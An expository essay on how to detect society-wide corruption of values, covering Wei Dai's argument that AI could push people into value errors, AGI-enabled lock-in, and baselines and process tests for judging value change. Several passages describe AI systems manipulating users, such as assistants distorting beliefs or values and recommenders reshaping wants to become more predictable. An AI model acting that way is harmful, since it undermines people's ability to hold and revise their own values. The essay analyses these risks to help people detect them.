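# Detecting Society-Wide Value Corruption Before It Becomes Irreversible

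## What value corruption is and why its victims may not notice it

Value corruption is a change in what people consider good, right or worth pursuing that is caused by manipulation, coercion or institutional failure, and that those people would have had good reason to reject. It can happen to one person, as in a cult, or to most of a society. Propaganda is a familiar cause. A press or school system that slowly stops serving its purpose can have the same effect without anyone intending it, and AI systems that hundreds of millions of people consult for advice may be a newer cause. Attempts to detect such a change draw on survey research, political science and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. All of these attempts are difficult because people whose values have changed judge the change by their new values, and may find nothing wrong with it.

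### Values, factual beliefs and stated attitudes

A person's values differ from her beliefs about facts and from the views she expresses. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the AI assistant Claude, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead her to think that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Her belief would then be false, but her values would be unchanged. Or she might know what the forest holds but, under pressure she does not notice, come to think that economic needs should override its protection. Her values would then have changed. Or she might still care about the forest but let an AI draft a public comment that fails to express her view. Her answer to an opinion poll could also misstate her view if she said she favoured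 the project for fear of her neighbours' disapproval. Political scientists call this preference falsification.

A count of public comments would record each of these as one more comment in favor of clearing the forest, but the remedies differ. An accurate survey of the land corrects the false belief, and a secret ballot lets her express her real view. Neither remedies the changed value, which is also the hardest of the three to see from outside because nothing she says is false or insincere.

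Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, unlike a preference, which applies in only one. This distinction matters for measurement because a population can change its mind about one forest without changing its values.

### Drift, corruption and moral progress

Value drift is any change in a society's values over time, whether good or bad. Corruption is one kind of drift, and moral progress, a change for the better, is another. Polls of the British on slavery in 1750 and 1850 would have shown enormously different results, and almost everyone today would call the change progress. A slave trader of 1750 who saw the later figures would have called it decay. Propaganda could produce a shift of the same size and speed. Whether a shift is corruption or progress depends on how it came about and what reasons people had to resist it, which poll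 numbers don't show.

Influence alone is not corruption either. Children defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, usually with good reason. People who use satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues do not count this as the kind of loss that concerns them, because people can still see the world accurately and act on what they care about as well as before. They say a doctor's position creates a potential for harm, since the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, if most people in a society take advice from the same few sources, someone has an opportunity to change their values, but that alone does not show that anyone has used it.

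### Wei Dai's argument and the replies to it

In December 2018, Wei Dai gave a general reason to expect human values to be vulnerable, in a post in the *Human-AI Safety* series on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI risk. The argument starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. They often go wrong on inputs outside the range of data they learned from, a problem researchers call distributional shift. They can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool them. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the standard case, in which an image classifier gives a nonsensical answer with very high confidence after some pixels of a picture are made darker and others lighter, by amounts too small for people to notice.

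Dai saw no reason to think human values are exempt. On this view, people judge sensibly within a small range of possible situations, and outside it their reactions may be close to random. An AI system could push people out of that range while sincerely trying to help them. It could give them so much power, or change their circumstances so fast, that their moral development cannot keep up. It could offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of today's addictive games. A system that tries to find out what people like most is in effect searching through human reactions, and it may find something that people react to strongly even though the judgement behind the reaction is worthless. An AI system could also, at a user's request, produce moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive.

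Dai's other worry was deliberate manipulation. Someone trying to change a person's values can easily check whether the attempt worked, because the target either accepts the new values or does not. A defender has no comparable test, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information or honest discussion. Cutting off all outside contact would keep out manipulation, but also most of what people learn from morally.

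In the discussion below the post, one commenter thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. The commenter argued that people who reason explicitly ought to notice when a gut reaction is wrong, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on images almost identical to their training images. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. Dai thought the check might protect people from most human persuaders, with Nazism and cults as possible exceptions, but doubted that it would stop a much more powerful optimiser. On balance, the commenter agreed that such persuasive but wrong arguments probably exist, though they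 found the case less clear than the one for machines.

Another commenter raised a more basic objection. A classifier that labels a school bus an ostrich is wrong because the picture shows a bus, but there is no comparable fact to check values against. If someone's values rank one very strange situation above another, the ranking cannot be mistaken by those values, and it is hard to say what other standard would apply. Dai had no formal answer and appealed to intuition: values that people learned as children about familiar situations, or that have a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than values that a cosmic ray might cause by striking the brain. Philosophical reasoning might then extend the less arbitrary values to new cases. This does not refute the objection, since it only expresses a hope that the missing standard can be found. The definition of corruption given above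 does not need a standard outside all human values. It requires only reasons that were available to the people affected, though it leaves open whose reasons count and as of what date.

A third commenter argued that either people can never identify the situations in which their values go wrong, and the problem is hopeless, or they can, and they are immune. This overlooks that a person may recognise a mistake ten years late, and that some people may recognise it while their neighbours do not. Any early warning has to come from those differences.

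There is little experimental support for the analogy. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) reports that adversarial examples built for image models also affect the human brain, and says that targeted manipulation of people is one of his largest fears about AI. The finding is about images, so extending it to values is still a guess.

### How a change could become permanent

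A society can recover from corrupted values as long as someone in it can still change them. Lock-in is the state in which no one inside the society can alter a set of values or the power behind it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define the term by probability instead. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if its outcome was notably uncertain before and far fewer possibilities have a real chance afterwards. Global value lock-in occurs when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Anyone who wants to raise an alarm needs to distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's best guess from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument. Finnveden, Riedel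 and Shulman acknowledge that their definition's failure to do this is a drawback.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with the reasons past regimes did not last. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Leaders died and their successors had other ideas. New technologies favoured new values, as farming probably favoured hierarchy, and coups succeeded when soldiers joined in or stood aside. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove most of these sources of change.

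An institution would first have to preserve its goals. Writing does this poorly because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. A stored digital mind could answer such questions in detail. Copying errors are solvable. If an institution keeps many copies and goes by the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Protecting computation takes a little more work. To hold the error rate constant over *w* operations, the hardware must grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w* instead of *w*, which is manageable even for enormous *w*. If the copies are kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

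An AI system's values can shift as it learns about the world, even if the original system is stored perfectly. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original, give each the evidence in a different order and compare their verdicts. Less-informed copies could supervise more-informed ones. If an argument reliably unsettled the systems, the institution could keep them from seeing it. Loyal AI systems would also do the work of soldiers and officials, so no coup could depend on disaffected staff, and they could watch the population. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that even one AI observer per person would take up only a small fraction of such an economy's output.

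The precautions against value drift prevent reflection equally well, so they would preserve corrupt values as effectively as good ones. According to Forethought, a value system that would prove incoherent under philosophical scrutiny could survive simply because the institution prevents that scrutiny.

All of this concerns what is feasible, and the three say little about how likely it is. They assume that an institution already dominates the world militarily and economically, and that someone has solved a simplified version of the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid and the ones about aligning AI systems and preventing drift as somewhat less certain. They are most confident that a regime could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by accepting complete stagnation.

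A dominant group could secure a few decades of stability, use those decades to secure a few centuries, and go on from there, so there may be no sharp moment at which values lock in. A monitor therefore could not count on seeing the deadline approach. The practical deadline also comes before full lock-in, when the people who would act on a warning lose the means to do so.

### Why the people affected may see nothing to correct

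People know when they lose their jobs, and voters can tell when their votes stop mattering. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that cultural change has no such signal, because culture shapes what people find meaningful and worth protecting or resisting. When culture changes, so do the preferences people use to judge it, and they experience the change as wanting different things. Sahoo uses "memetic capture" for a process in which AI agents progressively displace the ways human communities produce, select, pass on and contest their culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people cannot recognise the displacement. Public consultations, consumer boycotts and elections then offer weak protection, because they rely on people feeling that something is wrong.

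The argument is conceptual, and its strongest form, that victims cannot notice the corruption, goes too far. Sahoo's closest precedent is social media, whose recommendation algorithms he blames for radicalising politics and eroding trust within about a decade. Many people noticed and complained while it was happening. A society does not change all at once, and the people who have changed least can still compare its new values with the old ones. The argument supports only the more modest claim that the number of complaints is a poor guide to the amount of corruption.

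Experiments on individuals support that much. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students to rate on a nine-point scale how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. In the first of two experiments, 128 students with clear views returned seven to eleven weeks later and read a one-sided text. For half of them, the text contradicted their earlier answer, and these students were more likely to change their belief. When the students then tried to recall their original answers, their recollections leaned towards their current beliefs. Goethals and Reckman found the same in 1973 with high-school students who discussed bussing for racial integration. After a planted speaker shifted their attitudes, the students remembered their old views as closer to their new ones than they had been. The psychologist Michael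 Ross later proposed that people reconstruct their past opinions from their present ones, assuming that they have not changed much.

Wolfe and Williams studied a factual belief about spanking, partly because few students would feel committed to it. People may well remember their deep values better. Still, the results count against asking people whether their values have changed, which is the easiest method of detection.

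The same problem appears on a larger scale in the work of Sharma and colleagues, who used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted picture of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. People who had sent messages written by the AI often regretted it, some of them at once, but most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept them. The study detected no distorted value judgements, although users handed moral judgements over to the assistant to a severe degree in 0.01% to 0.1% of conversations. However, the method could register a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. The absence of detected cases is therefore as consistent with such distortion succeeding completely as with it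 hardly ever happening. User satisfaction is no better as a signal. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

### What a detector has to do

A method for detecting corruption has to work without complaints from the people affected. It must measure what they value separately from what they believe about the facts and what they think is safe to say. It must do this repeatedly over the years, because earlier values can't be recovered later from memory. It must compare the measurements with something other than the society's present values, because even a thoroughly corrupted society would pass a test based on its own values. It must also give warning while people can still argue, organise and vote. Sahoo, for example, proposes an index of human influence over culture that would force a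 review if it fell rapidly. These requirements conflict in practice, because collecting more years of data makes the comparison more reliable but delays the warning, while a method that warns early will sometimes flag moral progress as corruption.

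## Whether past, separate or reflective values can serve as a baseline

A corrupted society would approve of its own present values, so a monitor has to compare them with something else. It could use what the society valued in the past, what people outside the suspected influence value, or where values were heading before that influence began. It could also use what people conclude after informed discussion, what wiser versions of them would endorse, or which values help a culture survive. With any of these baselines, the monitor judges the values that a change produces. A separate approach, process testing, is to judge how people came to hold their values.

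Two cases show how the baselines perform: the rejection of slavery and the spread of an ideology that calls for the destruction of a minority. *Is moral progress a myth?* (Tupy, 2019) notes that slavery goes back to ancient Sumer, once existed throughout the world and is now illegal everywhere. A good baseline should clearly flag the spread of the ideology but not the rejection of slavery. This test already assumes a moral judgement, though one that very few people today would dispute.

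### A snapshot of the past

The simplest baseline is a record of what people valued at some earlier date. It requires surveys from that date or, for older periods, laws, sermons, diaries and court records, which mostly preserve the views of people who could write.

Measured against a snapshot from before the genocidal ideology spread, the ideology is correctly flagged as corruption. But if the snapshot comes from almost any slave-owning society, the monitor wrongly flags abolition, and the more completely people turned against slavery, the more corrupt they appear. The choice of date can also reverse the result for genocide, because a snapshot taken at the ideology's peak makes the later recovery look like corruption. Whoever picks the date must therefore already have an opinion about when the society's values were sound.

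A subtler version compares present values with the principles people once professed, not with how they acted. American slaveholders signed a declaration that all men are created equal, so abolition could count as the country finally acting on its own principles rather than as corruption. But genocidal movements also appeal to old principles, usually loyalty to the nation and the right to defend it, and falsely claim that a minority threatens the nation. The monitor would have to decide which of the old principles mattered most, and it couldn't settle that from a historical record.

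Ordinary change would also set off this alarm constantly. In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, the economist Robin Hanson lists some changes he has seen in his lifetime. Religion, patriotism and militarism have declined, acceptance of gay and transgender people has grown, norms against racist and sexist language have hardened, and parents have come under pressure to give their children far more attention. Comparing today's values with a snapshot from his youth would flag all of these changes. The snapshot is still useful for measuring how far values have moved.

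### People the influence has not reached

In a drug trial, researchers compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. A monitor could do the same with an influence on values. Suppose a radio station starts broadcasting hatred of a minority. In towns that can receive it, the share of people who want the minority gone rises from 20% to 50%. In similar towns out of range, it rises from 20% to 25%. The estimated effect of the station is the change among the exposed minus the change among the unexposed:

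(50 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 25 percentage points.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that was changing opinion everywhere, such as a recession. It requires measurements of both groups before and after the broadcasts, and some reason to believe that opinion in both groups would have changed by the same amount without them.

This comparison works well for the genocidal ideology as long as the ideology has not reached some comparable population. It goes wrong when applied to slavery. Abolitionist pamphlets and sermons were also an influence, and people who never encountered them were more likely to keep accepting slavery. The comparison would correctly show that abolitionists changed people's minds, but to call that change corrupt, the monitor would have to assume that people who have not heard a message have better values than people who have. That assumption is sometimes true of propaganda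 and often false of moral argument.

The method also fails as an influence becomes universal. Suppose AI systems advise 99% of a population. The few who abstain would be unusual people, such as those who live in remote places or, like the Amish, limit their use of technology for religious reasons, so their values would differ from everyone else's anyway. They would also be exposed indirectly, because they talk to neighbours who take the advice, and they live under laws that those neighbours wrote. Their values would therefore shift too, which narrows the gap between the groups and makes the influence look smaller than it is. Once everyone is exposed, there is no unexposed group left for comparison, and an influence that moved every person by the same amount would leave no difference within the society to detect, however large it was.

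Foreign countries could provide the missing comparison, but they are becoming less separate. Hanson's *Our Big Oops* describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and those to a single dominant culture among the world's elites. An influence that spreads through this shared culture, or through a few AI products sold everywhere, reaches the comparison countries at about the same time as everyone else. A monitor therefore has to measure an unexposed group early. Even then, the results show only what the influence did up to that point, and an AI system may give quite different advice five years later.

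### Where values were heading

A forecast can serve as a baseline without a second population. The monitor projects earlier trends forward and treats a large departure from them as suspect. This takes a long series of comparable measurements and a model of what drives the trends. Statisticians can build such forecasts for many attitudes, but even a perfect forecast would show only what people were going to value, whether or not they had good reason to.

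In the slavery case, a forecaster with records of several thousand years of slavery would have predicted more of it and seen abolition as an anomaly. A forecaster working in Britain in 1830, when the campaign against slavery was already strong, would have expected abolition. Both forecasts would have been reasonable. In the case of the genocidal ideology, detection depends largely on how fast it spread. A forecast would catch a movement that converted a tolerant country in five years. But if hatred had grown steadily for two generations, mass murder might lie close to the trend line, and the forecast would miss it.

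Some moral realists, who believe that moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, would give the long-run trend more authority. Over several centuries, societies around the world have turned against slavery, torture and wars of conquest and have extended the vote. These realists argue that such a broad change is hard to explain as coincidence and is best explained by people slowly discovering what is right. If so, a departure from the trend would be evidence of error.

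The trend has rival explanations, however. *Value evolution*, an essay on moral change, questions whether Americans abolished slavery as a result of reflection, and notes that the North had many textile mills. It similarly argues that most societies treated skill in combat as the greatest virtue until the weapons of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries made fighting too destructive a way to get rich or settle disputes. If economics and technology drove the trend, it could reverse when they change, and a forecast that took them into account would predict the reversal without giving a monitor any reason to object to it. The breadth of the trend is some evidence for the realist's explanation, since textile mills don't explain why women can vote. But to use the trend as a standard, a monitor has to accept that explanation, which is a contested claim about morality.

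### What people conclude after informed discussion

Another approach is to ask what people would think if they had good information and time to discuss the issues with people who disagree. The political scientist James Fishkin tests this with deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample, bring its members together to deliberate, and survey them again.

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on a deliberative poll held in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. The 526 participants were registered voters from across the United States. They read briefing materials checked by experts with opposing views, discussed the issues in moderated groups of about 13, questioned panels of competing experts, and gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 people answered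 the same questions without taking part. The share of Republican participants who agreed that undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%, while the control group's answers barely changed. Not every change favoured the left, since Democrats turned sharply against a government-funded savings bond for every newborn.

Using such a poll as a baseline would mean comparing what the public thinks with what a sample of the public thinks after deliberating. A wide gap would suggest that many people hold views they would not keep after a fair hearing of the arguments. This use fits the explanation Fishkin and colleagues suggest, which is that partisans had formed their views from one-sided arguments and had rarely faced the other side's, and that having to give reasons to one another made them care more about being accurate.

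It is less clear that the polls change people's values. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a 2021 online deliberation about climate change, with 962 participants and 661 controls. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Participants also became more worried and agreed more with factual statements about the climate, and those who changed most in these ways tended to change most on policy. Much of the change on policy could therefore come from people learning new facts while keeping the same values. Such a poll would be good at identifying a society whose opinions rest on false information, but less good at identifying one whose citizens know the facts and no longer care about the victims. The effects also need to last. In the Dallas experiment some faded, although differences in voting intention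 persisted for more than a year.

The nearest evidence on the genocidal ideology is encouraging. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in Bulgaria and Australia that moved participants towards more favourable treatment of the Roma and of Aboriginal people. But nobody prevented the organisers of those polls from presenting the minority's side. Where the ideology has already won, its supporters would sit on the committee that decides what counts as balanced. Even an honest committee would face a problem, because briefing materials for deliberative polls present the best case for and against each proposal. Giving extermination equal time would treat mass murder as a respectable option, while refusing to do so would rely on a moral premise that did not come from deliberation.

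Slavery shows why it matters who takes part in a deliberative poll. A poll of British voters in 1750 would have included planters and merchants but none of the people they enslaved. The Dallas sample had a milder version of this gap. It included no undocumented immigrants, because they cannot register to vote, though many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their experiences into the discussion. Eighteenth-century voters might have come to support abolition after a weekend of honest testimony, but nobody can know, and inviting enslaved people to testify would have conceded much of what abolitionists were fighting for.

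Software can also compromise the independence of this baseline. An AI-assisted platform moderated the climate deliberation instead of human moderators. It managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet participants and intervened when someone was uncivil, but the groups voted on matters such as whether they had discussed a proposal enough. If advice from AI systems is the suspected influence, a monitor would want to hold at least some deliberations without AI systems.

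### What idealised versions of people would endorse

A popular philosophical view takes this idea further. It holds that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. The idealised version might know all the relevant facts, imagine them vividly, and have resolved the contradictions in her own desires. This appears to provide a suitable baseline for monitoring, because a person's present values can be mistaken by a standard that is still her own. Corruption would be movement away from what she would endorse under ideal conditions.

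No data could settle what people would value after idealised reflection, since the idealised people do not exist. Deliberative polls offer weak evidence, and an AI model's prediction would be only as good as the theory of idealisation behind it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once held, as roughly his best guess about ethics, that people should value what their idealised selves would value. He came to doubt that this view could provide an authoritative standard, even in principle.

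Carlsmith's main difficulty is choosing the procedure that defines a person's ideal self. Full information corrects mistakes about means, such as drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin, but it does not settle how someone should weigh two things she wants for their own sake. Two fully informed versions of the same person may also end up with different values because they learned things in a different order. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns of its effect has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it, which depends on whether reading it counts as brainwashing or insight. A monitor of value corruption has to make the same distinction, and the appeal to an ideal self presupposes it.

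A person could use her present preferences to pick the procedure for idealizing her values, but then a fanatic who prefers never to hear opposing arguments gets an ideal self who never hears them. She could instead pick the procedure that her ideal self would approve, but that test is circular, and far too many procedures pass it. Effective brainwashing would usually pass, because people who have been through it usually describe it as the moment they saw the truth.

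On slavery, the reflective baseline works for people who accepted it out of ignorance. A London sugar buyer who fully understood life on a plantation might well have been horrified. But the baseline cannot correct the values of a slaveholder who understands everything, is perfectly consistent and does not care, or those of a well-informed believer in genocide. Defenders of the view can exclude such people by requiring the ideal self to be compassionate or impartial, but then that requirement is the main reason the baseline rules out slavery and genocide, and the idealisation adds little. Applying the baseline to a whole society also means combining the values of millions of ideal selves, and any voting rule would favour some of them over others.

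Carlsmith still sees some value in imagining idealized versions of himself. He expects these many possible selves to disagree about a great deal but agree that torturing cats would be a mistake, and he would treat them as advisers whom he may or may not follow. Similarly, if many different methods of reflection all lead to rejecting a value, a monitor has reason for concern, even though no single method is authoritative.

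### What helps a culture survive

Hanson judges values by whether they keep a culture alive. In his account, people copy the behaviour and values of prestigious associates, and cultures that copy badly adapted values eventually shrink or die. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that this process works only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection pressure, relative to how fast the environment changes and how fast cultures drift on their own. *Our Big Oops* argues that all of these conditions have worsened. Few distinct cultures remain, and they hardly ever die because of health, wealth and peace. Meanwhile, the world economy has been doubling in under twenty years, and activists push for changes that have little to do with survival. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he reads falling birth rates as a sign that the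 dominant world culture is already becoming less well adapted.

Data for a survival test are easier to get than data about an ideal self. A monitor could count distinct cultures, track how many people join and leave them, and compare their birth rates. But these data are a poor guide in both cases. Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many kinds of societies, so it would have scored highly on a survival test, while abolitionists closely fit Hanson's description of activists. One could reply that economies with free labour eventually outcompeted those with slaves. Even if that is true, the reply makes the wrongness of slavery depend on its profitability. The genocidal ideology fails the test only if its adherents lose, so a Third Reich that won the war and had a high birth rate would have passed.

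The test is also very slow, because differences in birth rates take centuries to reshape a culture. Hanson warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find a way to adapt without "mass death and fragmentation". If bad values are detected only when a culture collapses, it is too late to correct them. Survival still matters as a minimum condition, because a culture that dies out cannot correct its mistakes, and Hanson's conditions are worth watching for that reason. They indicate whether a society could still learn from its neighbours if its values went wrong.

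### Why a fixed standard may not stay fixed

Even if a society agrees on a standard and writes it down, people have to apply it, and their reading of it can change without their noticing.

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments on people. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant described as a remedy for itching that would in fact make them itch. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share fell in steps from a third to about 4%. As unethical proposals became rare, the second group began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, while the first group's standards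 stayed the same.

The researchers found the same effect when students judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue or purple. To try to prevent it with the dots, they warned some students that blue dots would become rarer and told others to be consistent, paying some of the latter for consistency. The students' idea of blue still widened. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, students' idea of blue narrowed.

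This could mislead a monitor in both directions. Judges in an improving society may start counting milder offences and so report no improvement. If a society is getting worse, they may grow used to serious abuses and stop counting borderline ones, just when an early warning depends on them. The second error is more dangerous, though the only direct evidence for it comes from experiments in which people judged coloured dots.

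Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people who search images for a target usually miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which is the opposite error. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that other researchers found the widening in judgements of women's bodies but not of men's, so it may depend on social expectations. They also trained a small neural network on the kind of shift that Levari's students had seen. When tested with one category rare, the network recognised only 61% of the rare category's members but nearly all of the common category's. Replacing human judges with software would not automatically solve the problem, and might cause a monitor to overlook rare abuses.

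A partial remedy is to keep a set of old cases with their original ratings and regularly mix them, unlabelled, into the new ones. If judges now rate the old cases differently, their standard has changed, but the comparison doesn't show whether it should have. Levari and colleagues rightly take no position on whether wider concepts are good or bad. After countries outlawed the ownership of human beings, for example, campaigners extended the word "slavery" to debt bondage and forced marriage, which a monitor committed to the original definition would have recorded as an error.

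### Whether corruption is only a matter of viewpoint

Sceptics conclude more broadly from these failures that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another, and that there is no neutral position from which to choose between the two systems. If they are right, people who warn of value corruption are only expressing their dislike of a change.

None of these baselines is neutral, but that does not make every judgement of corruption arbitrary. People with very different moralities agree about many particular cases, and a monitor can begin with those.

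A better reply is that people can object to how they acquired a value without first agreeing on which values are correct. A planter and an abolitionist in 1830 would have disagreed about slavery, but each would have been angry to learn that someone had changed his mind by forging evidence, threatening his family, or keeping every contrary book from him. Hanson observes that people dislike having others manipulate their beliefs and dread losing control of their deep values even more. A standard based on this shared objection still contains a moral premise, that nobody should change people's values by means they would reject if they understood them. People with most moral views have reason to accept that premise for their own protection, but they are less reliable about extending it to their opponents. A zealot who believes that souls are at stake may think a lie that saves them is justified.

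## Judging how values changed instead of which values resulted

A process test builds on the objection to manipulation that the planter and the abolitionist shared. An assessor can use one without deciding whether the new values are better than the old.

### Three people who came to love jazz

Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values are malleable, and that some ways of changing them are legitimate while others are not. She illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make every member love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the software that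 chooses which videos to show someone next, offers a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

All three end up with the same value, so any difference must lie in how they came to hold it. Ammann considers how far the person determined the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel does well by both criteria. He acted on an inkling of a value he could not yet appreciate, and he could have given up in any week. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never went looking for jazz, and the company behind the software wanted to make money, perhaps by exploiting compulsive habits. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and she presents her account as a starting point.

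Finley's case matters most for monitoring a whole society, because few influences on millions of people look like a cult. Illegitimate value change can also happen without anyone intending harm. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann describes how a system that predicts what people want can improve its score by making their wants more predictable. An AI assistant might lead someone who occasionally enjoys trying new dishes to ask for a burger and fries every time. A commenter replied that most recommender systems only look for the item a user is most likely to engage with right now, so they narrow tastes by accident, whereas systems that maximise engagement over a long period have an incentive to change the user. The commenter suggested judging an AI system's actions by the values a person would have had without it, but admitted that this could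 also prevent good changes that only the system would have prompted.

### Acceptance that power has produced

In *Truth and truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams considered a weaker group that accepts a story justifying a stronger group's greater power. He held that the weaker group's acceptance justifies nothing if the stronger group's power is the basic cause of that acceptance. He called this the critical theory test, after the tradition of social criticism he took it from.

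Applied crudely, the test would condemn all schooling, because pupils often attend under compulsion, and a good teacher who replaces compulsion with persuasion is still using a form of power. Williams therefore asked whether people would abandon a belief once they properly understood how they had acquired it. For example, a woman who remembers that the law forced her to attend geometry lessons has no reason to doubt what she learned in them.

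Williams imagined how people at the bottom of a hierarchy might work through this question. At first they believe that the system is basically just. They then notice that they believe this only because members of the upper group, the "instructors", trained them to. Next they see that the instructors have the authority to teach this only if the system is in fact just, so the justification is circular. Finally they realise that the instructors' position explains why the instructors believe and teach that the system is just, whether or not it is. The teaching now gives the weaker group no reason to accept the system. Belief in mathematics survives the same reflection because teachers have no obvious motive to teach it unless it is probably true, and because the lessons show pupils other ways to check it. In Williams's final version, a moral belief loses its support when people hold it only because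 of someone's power and their holding it serves the interests of whoever has that power.

Much depends on what counts as understanding properly. Williams saw that almost any belief will pass if people judge its history by all their current beliefs, and that if they use an outsider's beliefs instead, the outsider's values decide the result. He wanted people to start from their current beliefs and revise them step by step. In a later essay, reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, he defended the principle but conceded how hard it is to decide when power has "produced" people's acceptance.

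Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, thinks this difficulty is fatal. To find out whether power produced a citizen's assent, an assessor must work out whether he would have assented without that power. If a man's school taught him to support the regime, he opposes it in some imaginable histories without that teaching and supports it in others, and the assessor has no basis for choosing between them. Newey expects assessors to choose according to their own politics, so that people who already dislike a regime will conclude that it manufactured its support. The test also rejects too much, including belief in Boyle's law, a basic law about gases, which schools teach under the same compulsion.

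These objections work best against a test that requires imagining the power absent. Williams's reflective question doesn't require this, and Boyle's law passes it. An assessor can put the question to people by telling them how they came to hold a view and seeing whether they keep it. But someone has to write that account, so Newey's worry about politics remains. He also describes a "power loop", in which an authority uses its power in trying to justify itself to the people under it. A government would be in such a loop if it surveyed its citizens to prove that they supported it freely.

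Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a test for circular reasoning and argues that it wrongly classifies some cases as domination. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a group of outsiders. This gives the ruler and everyone else, the insiders, a shared identity that leads the insiders to accept the ruler's claims. The ruler's power has produced their acceptance, so it fails the test. But the ruler has coerced only the outsiders, and may be as deluded as the insiders are. Aytac would therefore discount acceptance only if the power that produced it was also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. Support produced by indoctrination in compulsory schools would still fail, as would support that depends on censorship.

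The added condition may suit Aytac's theory of when a state dominates its subjects, but it excludes too many cases to work for detecting value corruption. A majority that learns to despise a minority because its leaders mistreat that minority is one of the cases a monitor most needs to catch, even if nobody ever threatened the majority.

### Four hard cases

Childhood education fails both of Ammann's criteria as they stand, because small children neither choose their upbringing nor have the power to stop it. She names parenting and education as cases on which she still wants to test her account. Leaving children without moral teaching would hardly make them freer, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) notes that democratic theorists see developing values such as fairness and tolerance as a core responsibility of institutions. Moral lessons also pass Williams's test less easily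 than geometry does, since a teacher cannot show a class how to check that cruelty is wrong the way she can show them how to check a proof. It helps to ask whether a lesson serves the children who learn it, as a rule against hitting does, or someone else, as a lesson in loyalty to the ruling party does. It also matters whether the children can question the lesson when they grow up.

The two accounts differ on religious conversion. Someone who reads and prays for years before joining a church resembles Daniel, and someone who joins because the congregation was kind to her when she was lonely is closer to Finley. Williams's question may have no agreed answer here, because the convert credits God and her brother credits the loneliness, so they disagree about what a proper understanding of her conversion would be. Ammann's second criterion is easier to apply, because an observer can find out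 whether people who leave lose their homes, jobs or children. But a commenter on Ammann's account compared some worthwhile changes to a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A nun who takes lifelong vows may knowingly give up the option of turning back.

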